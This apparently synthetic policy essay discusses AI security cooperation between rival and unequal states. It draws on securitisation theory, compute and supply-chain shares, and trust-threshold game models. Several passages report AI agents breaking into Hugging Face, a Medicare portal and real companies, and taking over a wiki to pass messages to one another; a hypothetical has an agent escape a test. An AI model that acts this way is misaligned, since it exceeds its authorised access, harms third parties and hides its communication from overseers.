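# AI security cooperation between unequal states: building trust, sharing risk standards and checking compliance without emergency measures

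## What a second-order security policy is and what it is said to require

Governments that cooperate on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) may warn one another of accidents, agree on which systems are dangerous, or check that each keeps its promises. Many of these governments are rivals, and few are equals. One state may control the most capable AI models, the chips that run them or the markets where companies sell them, and a weaker state then depends on its decisions. A second-order security policy is one proposed basis for cooperation between such states. It targets the conditions that make harm possible, and it relies on lasting precaution and regulation instead of the emergency powers that governments claim against an enemy. The idea comes from security studies, a branch of international relations, where scholars first developed it for climate change.

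A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers called model weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Training and running a model take computing power, or compute, usually from specialised chips in data centres. Nobody can tell what a model can do just by inspecting its weights, so developers and governments rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. A state can therefore guard weights against theft, restrict the sale of chips, or demand to see test results.

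### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Scholars of the Copenhagen School, a group in security studies, hold that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody persuades others to treat it as a matter of survival, so security is not an objective condition. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out this theory in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and called the process securitisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) list its parts in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. The referent object is the thing that needs protection, traditionally the nation-state. An existential threat endangers its survival. A securitising actor, often a political leader, declares the threat, and an audience accepts or rejects the declaration. If the audience accepts it, the actor has more freedom to take exceptional measures, which bypass ordinary law, procedure or review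 on grounds of urgency or survival.

An issue can be securitised whether or not the danger is real. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, a successful securitisation means only that the portrayal was persuasive, and a government can use a persuasive portrayal to justify authoritarian measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, stresses that publics, legislatures or other relevant groups must accept the framing and tolerate the extraordinary response, so a speech alone is not enough. It adds that some kinds of AI are easier to securitise because people do not use them themselves, and so have no direct experience to weigh against an abstract story of danger.

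In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Olaf Corry (2012) argued that the politics of risk has its own logic, disputing the view that it is security politics with exceptional measures made permanent and extended to hypothetical dangers. He defined a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. For example, an arsonist is a threat to a town, while timber houses built wall to wall are a risk. The police can catch the arsonist, but reducing the risk from the houses takes building rules and inspections for as long as the town stands. Corry described this as a kind of "second-order" security politics, one step removed from the direct cause of harm, and used the term "riskification" for presenting an issue in this way.

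Lingevičius (2025), in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, a dissertation on the European Union's AI policy, breaks Corry's model into three elements. The first is a referent object, as in securitisation. The second is a set of conditions of possibility for harm, which replaces the threat. The third is a governance programme, which replaces extraordinary measures and aims at mitigation and management rather than defence and deterrence. Lingevičius adds international engagement as a fourth element, partly because policymakers increasingly describe AI risks as internationally contested. This addition exposes a gap in the first three that matters for cooperation. They describe how a political community comes to manage a risk, but not what happens when a second government, which distrusts the first, has to manage the same risk.

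Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare threat-based securitisation, risk-based securitisation and normal politics, which they also call politicisation. They take this comparison from *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023). The first three rows of the table below follow the comparison, and the last applies it to the use of AI to help develop biological weapons, a danger that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells discuss.

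| | Threat-based securitisation | Risk-based securitisation | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers present the issue | A direct, existential harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm to something governable | Something that governments can measure, adapt and modify |
| What the policy aims at | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit after trade-offs with other goods |
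| What it justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival | Precaution, including safety margins | Giving up some of one good for another |
| AI help with biological weapons | A named enemy is about to build a pathogen with a model, so the government seizes the model by decree | Capable models and unscreened DNA orders bring such weapons within more people's reach, so developers must test and limit their models and sellers must screen orders | The same models speed up medical research, so legislators weigh misuse against cures and may settle for lighter rules |

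The same measure can belong in more than one column. A legislature could pass a law requiring DNA sellers to screen their orders, and could do so after an ordinary debate about costs, as a standing precaution, or overnight against a named enemy. The text might be the same in all three cases, but opponents would have had very different chances to be heard, and repeal would face different obstacles. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw the line in a similar place. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training and their evaluation results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard that requirement as normal politics, since the pharmaceutical and aviation industries have comparable duties. They think a regime in which a government or an intergovernmental agency registered, monitored and controlled every system above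 a certain capability would probably need a securitisation first.

Scholars disagree about whether the middle column is a form of securitisation. Corry says it is not, and he wanted to keep the older term precise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it risk-based securitisation, and *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) places risk and threat on one continuum. If Corry is right, a government that adopts a second-order policy has left emergency politics behind, but if risk and threat lie on a continuum, it has only moved some distance away and can slide back.

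### What the 2025 study counted

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, both of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, studied how AI becomes a security issue in the United States. They collected twenty-five speech acts, meaning official documents and public statements from people with the authority or influence to shape debate. The texts came from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press, mainly CNN and *The New York Times*. They used software to tag passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from theory and added more after a first round of reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and how often codes appeared together, and interpreted the passages behind the counts.

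Their clearest contrast is between two official texts. In the 2023 executive order, "regulation" makes up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, "militarization" has the larger share, at 10.67% compared with 3.34% for "regulation". The commission's report also refers to China 696 times. The share for "militarization" is higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report. Two of the twenty-five texts fit neither kind of securitisation. One of them, a State Department statement of September 2024, does not mention an enemy, a future danger or anything in need of protection.

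The gap between the order and the commission's report is about six to one in each direction, large enough that even many coding errors would not erase it. Its cause is less clear. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point first to institutions: a security commission speaks of adversaries because defence is its business. They also consider the party in power, since most of the threat-oriented documents date from the first Trump administration and the risk-oriented ones are more common under Biden. Comparing the commission's report with the executive order cannot separate these explanations, because the two differ in both respects. Trump's December 2020 order on the government's use of trustworthy AI counts against a purely partisan explanation, since it mostly treats security in terms of second-order consequences. Genre may also matter. An executive order instructs agencies to make and apply rules,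 so we would expect it to use a lot of regulatory vocabulary whatever its author feared.

Counts of words and codes show emphasis, and they can show which ideas appear together if the reader allows for how common each idea is. Across the whole collection, "security" accompanies about 23% of the "threat" codings (90 of 383) and about 13% of the "risk" codings (145 of 1,135). The larger raw count for "risk" is therefore not good evidence that American security talk is mainly about risk. The link between regulation and risk is better supported. "Regulation" accompanies roughly 6% of the "risk" codings, under 2% of the "threat" codings and one of the 255 "adversary" codings.

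Counting words cannot show whether an audience believed what it heard, and by the Copenhagen School's definition there is no securitisation without that belief. Nor can it show whether a government went on to bypass any law. The study of Dutch climate policy partly addressed this problem. Its researchers sorted vocabulary into risk words ("long-term", "probability", "precaution") and threat words ("urgent", "existential", "survival"), met regularly to keep the coding consistent between research partners, and then interviewed seven policymakers and experts to find out where practice departed from the documents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells worked from texts alone. The same limit applies to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026), which maps the words that surround "safety" in American, European and Chinese policy documents. Guo and Zhang caution that such texts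 record an ideal of governance and not necessarily its enforcement. Their results also show that equal word counts could stand for different concerns in different countries. In the American texts the closest neighbour of "safety" is "robustness", while in the Chinese texts the closest neighbour of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is "stability".

### The conditions

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this analysis to argue for a policy centred on risk. Following Corry, they expect that security would then no longer require an existential threat. It would also stop being the central concern, which would leave room for social and economic aims, and long-term planning would replace the criteria of emergency. In the long run, they would like AI to move beyond this risk-based approach into normal politics, where it would be one subject of legislation among others.

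They concede that geopolitical competition and power asymmetries, meaning unequal control over things like models, chips, markets and rule-making, make this hard. They say an effective second-order policy will need to "build trust among international actors" and "manage risks in a transparent and standardized manner". They add that regulatory frameworks will have to adapt quickly enough to keep up with the technology, "without resorting to exceptional measures".

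The article states these conditions in a single sentence, and the study does not test them. Its twenty-five texts come from one country and record how people there talk, whereas the conditions concern what two or more governments would have to do. The article presents the conditions as necessary, but not as sufficient. It does not specify their order, so it is unclear whether trust must exist before governments share information about risks or could grow out of the sharing. It also does not specify how much trust is needed or whose standards would apply.

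Giving up exceptional measures is almost part of the definition of a second-order policy, because a government that rules by emergency decree is no longer pursuing one in Corry's sense. But one can imagine a second-order policy that lacks trust, transparency, common standards or up-to-date rules, so the claim that it needs them to work is empirical and could be false.

### Objections to governing by risk

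Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves worry that a politics of risk never ends, because a condition that makes harm possible may last indefinitely, whereas an enemy can surrender. They accept that risk-based policy can spread a diffuse sense of insecurity through public and private life until it seems normal. The Dutch study cites a description of climate risk policy as "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency". Corry and Tom Hobson share the concern in *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023). They warn that risks, because they can be distant and uncertain, widen security into a pervasive politics of unease and can make exceptional measures general. Their example is the "vulnerable world hypothesis" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered what it would take to stop anyone from developing a technology capable of destroying civilisation. They read it as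 leading to pervasive surveillance of the whole planet.

Climate policy offers more reassuring evidence. Oels (2012) reported no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures in that field, despite talk of climate change as a security problem. Mathilda Englund and Karina Barquet, in *Threatification, riskification, or normal politics* (2023), found that extreme weather in 2005 pushed Swedish debate on climate adaptation towards the language of risk, but the government kept using existing tools. Rhinard and colleagues compared Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and found risk-oriented securitisation presented as "business as usual", though a measure that passes as routine may also escape scrutiny. Climate adaptation is also an easy test, because Sweden loses nothing to a rival by preparing for floods, whereas a state that restrains its AI developers may fear losing an advantage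 to one. The climate cases show that risk politics can remain ordinary, but not whether it would under competition.

There is also evidence that the logics of risk and threat are hard to keep apart. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) examines why speakers describe climate change in apocalyptic terms and then propose piecemeal, technocratic management. It argues that the apocalyptic talk makes this management legitimate. Odeyemi (2021), in *Conceptualising climate-riskification for analysing climate security*, also grants that the two logics intersect, but he maintains that the concept of riskification remains useful and finds the process at work in UN Security Council debates. This suggests that the patient regulation of AI that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want may draw its political support from warnings of extinction, even though they classify such warnings as the language of threat.

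Another objection is that risk assessments help to produce the threats they measure, as Aanonsen (2025) argues in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*. The relevant chapter, first published as an article written with Rita Augestad Knudsen, compares two systems. Prevent, part of Britain's counter-terrorism programme, uses assessment tools to identify individuals "at risk" by their characteristics, and so depends on a prior idea of what a normal person is like. EINSTEIN, which the US government began in 2003 to detect intruders in its computer networks, first matched traffic against the signatures of known attacks. It later adopted anomaly detection, in which software looks for departures from the usual pattern of data and keeps revising what counts as usual. In both cases, the tool determines what is identified as dangerous. Aanonsen also describes how this kind of precaution shifts the burden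 of proof onto anyone who wants to wait because the situation is unclear, since the unknown itself counts as a sign of risk.

Aanonsen goes further and concludes that the production of insecurity has little to do with real or imagined risk. Two case studies of assessment tools are not enough to support that conclusion, since a pathogen is lethal whether or not an evaluation covers it. The narrower point is sound, though, and applies directly to AI. If two states agree to restrict models that pass a certain test of biological knowledge, the test determines which models legally count as dangerous, and a skill that nobody thought to test will be treated as safe. The shifted burden of proof could do particular damage between rivals, because a government that keeps its laboratories closed for ordinary commercial reasons would look guilty for its silence. The sensible response is to publish how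 an assessment works and let affected parties contest it, rather than abandon assessment and leave states to judge by suspicion.

The objection with the most history behind it is that great powers seldom put a common danger ahead of their rivalry. Buzan and Wæver, in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), coined the term macrosecuritisation for attempts to securitise something on a scale above the individual state, such as a danger to all of humanity. Their school had long held that such attempts struggle, because states easily cast each other as threats but it is difficult to find an audience for a danger to the whole system. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, studied the failures in his doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page. He examined the attempt at international control of atomic energy from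 1942 to 1946, the creation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. In his account, the outcome depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus, and that depends on whether a story about protecting humanity or one about protecting the nation prevails among them. Which story prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence domestic securitising actors have over their audiences, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritisation fails when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger.

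Both stories appear in the American debate about AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most technical and scientific organisations spoke of humanity as a whole. Examples include the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of scientists held in 2023 and 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued instead in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that rivals such as China threatened the free world. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply that draws on Sears, argues that this kind of story helps create the dangerous world it describes.

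Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept Sears's account of past failures but think that national self-interest can sometimes lead states to adopt the same protections that global concern would. A state that fears an AI-assisted biological attack on its own territory may force developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which also makes other countries safer. If the US government made companies guard their model weights against copying by China, terrorists would also find the weights harder to steal. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, because states dismantled their programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the convention.

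The precedent supports them only up to a point. Those governments had already concluded that they were better off without the weapons. A government that expects a decisive advantage from AI will conclude the opposite, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge this when they warn that national securitisation may speed up a race. Their better defence is that a second-order policy requires less than Sears's cases did. The United States and China, now in talks over AI, would not have to agree that humanity is in mortal danger, only that certain conditions are bad for each of them. This matters because early agreement on an existential danger is rare. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb to examine how a dangerous technology becomes permanent. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, explains that opinion was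 divided when the bomb was new. President Truman was only half persuaded that it called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely recognised, too much had been built around the weapons for anyone to remove them easily. Rules that need only a shared belief that harm is possible could start sooner.

Even if the great powers agreed, weaker states would still have a complaint. Hobson and Corry ask who defines the "humanity" that a global security policy protects. They fear that dominant interests could be presented as the interest of all, with a global security elite acting as an extension of existing hierarchies. They were writing about existential security, an emergency politics for the whole species, but common risk standards raise the same question. Someone has to decide which harms count and how much danger is tolerable,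 and the states that own the models and testing laboratories are best placed to do so. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells name power asymmetries as an obstacle to their policy, but none of their conditions gives weaker states a say in setting the standards.

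## Measuring unequal power and its effect on cooperation

A state can be weak in one part of AI and strong in another. The United States trains the most capable models, but one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the chips that run them, and chipmakers need rare earths that come mostly from China. A single ranking of AI powers would hide these differences. Five kinds of power cover most of what matters for an agreement: frontier models, chips and data centres, markets and supply chains, rule-making, and information about incidents. For each, it is useful to record what one state could withhold from another and how long the other would need to replace it.

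A measure of power over the AI supply chain should record ownership and location separately. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and traces them across 47 countries and territories. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of these elements, but only one of the nine is supplied from within Switzerland. Vietnam's own firms supply one element, while four are supplied from its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. A government can inspect or close a foreign-owned factory within its borders, and it can pass laws that bind a company based there even if the company's factory is abroad. Liu and Turobov point out that neither ownership nor location guarantees control.

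### The five lines in late 2026

American companies have the most capable frontier models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it might reach nine. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) describes American and Chinese models as only about 3% apart in performance, the smallest difference on record. The estimates in months and the performance figure can both be right, because two models that score near the top of a test cannot differ by much on it, even if one reached that level months earlier.

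The gap also depends on which skill is measured. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading capability index at its launch in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

Secure access to a good model can matter more to a weaker state than building the best one. Cain describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leading American models refused to help Hugging Face's security staff investigate, so the staff downloaded GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and ran it on their own machines. Governments can also cut off access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and a US export-control order suspended access until 1 July. Downloading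 a model's weights leaves a state less exposed to such decisions than renting access, because nobody can easily recall the weights.

Compute is distributed less evenly between countries than AI models are. The research organisation Epoch AI traces chips through customs records, and its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States. The table also includes an older Epoch AI estimate and the scenario assumptions in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The rows count different things, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not by itself show that China's share fell. Some of the smaller figures are what remains after subtraction.

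| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Performance of AI computing clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Assumed ownership of AI compute in 2031 | About 69% | About 15% | About 16%, including 5% for Europe |

Germany, Japan and France, long strong in supercomputing, have only marginal shares of AI compute. The American share may still be growing. The United States accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies more on weaker ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of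 the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction.

Outsiders know China's total AI compute only roughly. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is accurate, the total could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.9 million. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also counts the chips that Chinese companies use remotely and concludes that smuggling and remote access probably supply almost half of China's AI compute. Estimates of the overall American advantage range from about seven to one, in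 Wang's article, to about nine to one, in Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Negotiators of an agreement to limit each side's compute would start with this uncertainty.

Supply chains give other states leverage over the leading AI powers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts more than ten times as many data centres in the United States as in any other country, but the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest chip features. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* explains that even the new factories in the United States still depend on a global supply chain. China has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, according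 to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). Even a small share can matter, because a missing input can stop a production line if nobody else makes it. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

Trade totals are a poor guide to this sort of leverage. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites figures from the insurer Allianz Trade that put China's share of exports of AI-related goods at 18%, Taiwan's at 12% and Hong Kong's at 11%. That makes Hong Kong look almost equal to Taiwan, though buyers could replace a trading centre far more easily than TSMC's factories. Governments may also overlook leverage they have. Liu and Turobov read 117 policy documents and found no mention of a third of the 137 elements they looked for.

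Markets matter because sales pay for compute and because foreign companies want access to customers. The United States is again far ahead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a state or bloc with many customers can set conditions for entry even if it trains no frontier models. The European Union sets such conditions, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security policy centre, credits Europe with some of the world's most demanding AI rules. South Korea and Brazil have also passed AI laws. A state has rule-making power if its rules change how developers abroad build or test their models, but this power is limited because developers can keep their newest models out of its market.

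Weaker states are at their greatest disadvantage in getting information about incidents. An American executive order of June 2026 set up work on a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, and laws in California and New York require developers to report serious incidents. Other governments may learn only what a company or Washington chooses to tell them, even about harm within their own borders. Parrack recounts that OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and took over a German software wiki to leave each other messages. Cain reports that Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 tests and found three occasions on which Claude had broken into a real company. Two of the three companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Technical skill can earn a state a better position,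 as it did when Britain assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

### Relative gains and promises that may not last

An agreement can leave both sides better off and still fail because one side gains more. International relations scholars call this the problem of relative gains. If shared safety tests would save the leading state two months of delays and its rival five, both would gain, but the lead would shrink by three months. The leading state may refuse if it fears what its rival would do with that time.

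This reasoning is common in the American debate. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task is to avoid wasting its advantage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, likewise think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Parrack agrees that the lead matters but thinks the United States can slow its frontier research without losing it, because its real advantage is in compute. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Those figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If so, an American lab that halved its research compute would lose about 30% of its speed but still work about a third faster than its rival, and it could use the freed compute for safety and security.

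The calculation fails if the rival can take the results without doing the research. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They separate what China could build with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from American work, including through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). A rival that depended mainly on copying could catch up with a slower leader but would have trouble overtaking it. Better security would therefore make restraint safer, and a government might reasonably insist on better security before agreeing to restraint.

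Even a division of gains that both sides accept today may not last if the balance of power shifts. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain, because it will later be able to demand better terms and no higher authority can enforce the promise. The political scientist James Fearon used this commitment problem in the 1990s to explain why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose one state can now insist on 60% of the benefits of an agreement but expects that in five years it could insist on only 40%. Its rising partner may sincerely offer to keep the original division, but a new leader, or the same one under pressure, could later ask for more. The first state may therefore refuse the agreement and use its advantage while it has one.

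Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of AI. If they think a rival is about to gain the means for a disarming strike, they may attack first, even when no such strike is technically possible.

In AI, each of the two leading states could see the other as the rising power. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips, which would leave China further behind, but Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11% to 15%. Rapid growth makes the problem worse. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at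 that rate for two more years, today's chips would make up only about a sixth of it, so a bargain based on the present distribution would depend mostly on chips that haven't been built yet.

Weaker states also face the commitment problem. A leading state may promise them access to models or chips in return for accepting common rules, but it needs their cooperation less as its lead grows. The suspension of Fable 5 shows how abruptly access can stop. American policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining over export controls and enforcing them strictly. A weak state is safer with benefits that arrive early, such as trained staff or installed equipment, than with a promise of access in ten years.

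### How much trust an agreement needs

A small game-theory model helps show the effect of unequal power. Two states each choose between racing and restraint, such as delaying an AI model until it passes agreed tests. The illustrative numbers below rank the outcomes for one state, and higher is better.

| | Partner shows restraint | Partner races |
|---|---|---|
| State shows restraint | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

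A state that expects its partner to show restraint does best by doing the same, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If it expects its partner to race, it does better by racing too, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game because both states prefer mutual restraint, and each needs only the assurance that the other will go along. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would do better by racing whatever its partner did.

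Let *p* be the probability that the partner is trustworthy, meaning that it will show restraint. A state that shows restraint can expect 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 3*p*. A state that races can expect 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice if 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 0.5. This value is the trust threshold, the probability of the partner's good faith above which a state gains by cooperating.

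The same steps work for other payoffs. Let *L* be the loss from being exploited, the payoff for mutual racing minus the payoff for restraint against a racing partner. Let *G* be the gain from matching a partner's restraint, the payoff for mutual restraint minus the payoff for racing against a restrained partner. Restraint has the higher expected payoff if *p* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *G*).

| Situation | Changed payoff | *L* | *G* | Trust threshold |
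|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Exploitation costs a weak state more | Exploited: −2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Racing pays a leader more | Racing against restraint: 2.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| The state detects cheating early | Exploited: 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| A leader tempted by racing detects cheating early | 2.8 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Any racing endangers both states | Every outcome with racing falls by 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

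The weak state and the leader both need much more trust than in the starting case, the weak state because it fears a loss from which it could not recover, and the leader because restraint means giving up a large prize. Reassurance that suits one may therefore do little for the other. The leader's threshold would reach 1 if its prize rose to 3, and with any larger prize, no amount of trust would make restraint its better option.

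The thresholds also affect each other. A leader that knows its weaker partner needs a probability of 0.75 may doubt that the partner will show restraint, and therefore lower its own estimate of *p*. The two states can then fail to reach an agreement that both want.

A large lead need not raise the leader's threshold. Parrack argues, in effect, that the United States would still have far more compute if China cheated, and so would lose little. That makes *L* smaller and can offset the temptation to race, but the possibility of theft makes *L* larger again. Measuring power helps to identify which of these payoffs is likely to change.

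Early detection lowers the starting threshold more than any other change in the table. Whatever the detection method, it lets a state end its own restraint before the cheating has harmed it much. Qi Haotian 祁 (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), reaches a similar conclusion after sorting AI relations by how serious a risk is and how easily people can identify it. He expects states to cooperate on serious risks that are easy to identify, even without strategic trust, and to compete when serious risks are hard to identify. He also warns that states judge the same risk differently, so some are more willing to cooperate than others.

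The last row shows formally why a second-order policy is appealing. If racing by either state endangers both, exploitation becomes less attractive, and the threshold falls even though nobody has become more honest. This works only if governments believe in the danger, and scholars disagree about whether competition will convince them. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race could give rivals a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage argues that racing makes companies and countries cut corners. Brundage's argument is stronger as long as rivals have reasons to hide their progress, because speed without openness would leave them no better informed.

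Nobody has measured the payoffs in this model, and it leaves out a great deal, including the fact that states deal with each other repeatedly. A state that cheats this year may lose its partner's cooperation for many years. That strengthens the case for restraint, unless a government believes that one victory would settle the contest permanently.

The model also treats each state as one decision-maker, though private companies build most AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. A government may sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to restrain one of its companies, so *p* has to reflect both the government's honesty and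 its control over those companies.

More than two states may need to take part, and trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. If each of five partners is 90% likely to show restraint, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five show restraint is only 59%. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a small "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. A smaller membership would improve the odds that every member shows restraint, but most of the weaker states would have to live with standards they had no part in setting.

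## Starting cooperation before there is trust

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want states to build trust, but they leave open whether trust has to exist before other cooperation can start. Two analysts disagreed about this in September 2026, after the United States proposed that it and China alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) quote both in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said that substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought an alert mechanism could work without strategic trust because it only requires both sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities.

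Chen was thinking of sensitive subjects such as AI weapons and distillation, and Sun of an exchange of warnings. These need very different amounts of trust, because the trust threshold depends on what a state loses if its partner cheats. A government that pauses a frontier project while its rival carries on may lose its lead, while one that appoints a duty officer whom the rival never calls loses only the officer's salary. If that smaller loss is 0.05 and the gain from a working contact is 1, the contact is worth having even when the partner is only 5% likely to act in good faith.

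Chen's objection is stronger once somebody uses the channel. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Washington reports through the channel that it escaped from a test. Beijing has to decide whether to believe this, even though a government behind a deliberate attack would send the same message. Opening a channel takes little trust, but acting on its messages can take much more. Chen's position also leaves room for starting small. In November he told Ng (2026) that an easy deal on farm goods could help to build mutual trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

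### Signals that a dishonest state would avoid

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how one state can convince another of its good faith. Promises are weak evidence because an untrustworthy state can make them as easily as an honest one. The state instead has to send a costly signal, a gesture that gives up or risks so much that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to make it.

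A convincing gesture must require a greater sacrifice from a dishonest state than from an honest one; a large sacrifice alone is not enough. Suppose both states value mutual racing at 1. The honest state values mutual restraint at 3, so it gains 2 by persuading its partner to show restraint. The dishonest state plans to race against the restrained partner, which it values at 4, so it gains 3. If each would lose 2.5 by making a gesture, only the dishonest state would make it. The surest way to make a gesture convincing is to give up something useful mainly for cheating.

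Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union could defend its own territory without those divisions there, but would have needed them for a surprise attack on the West.

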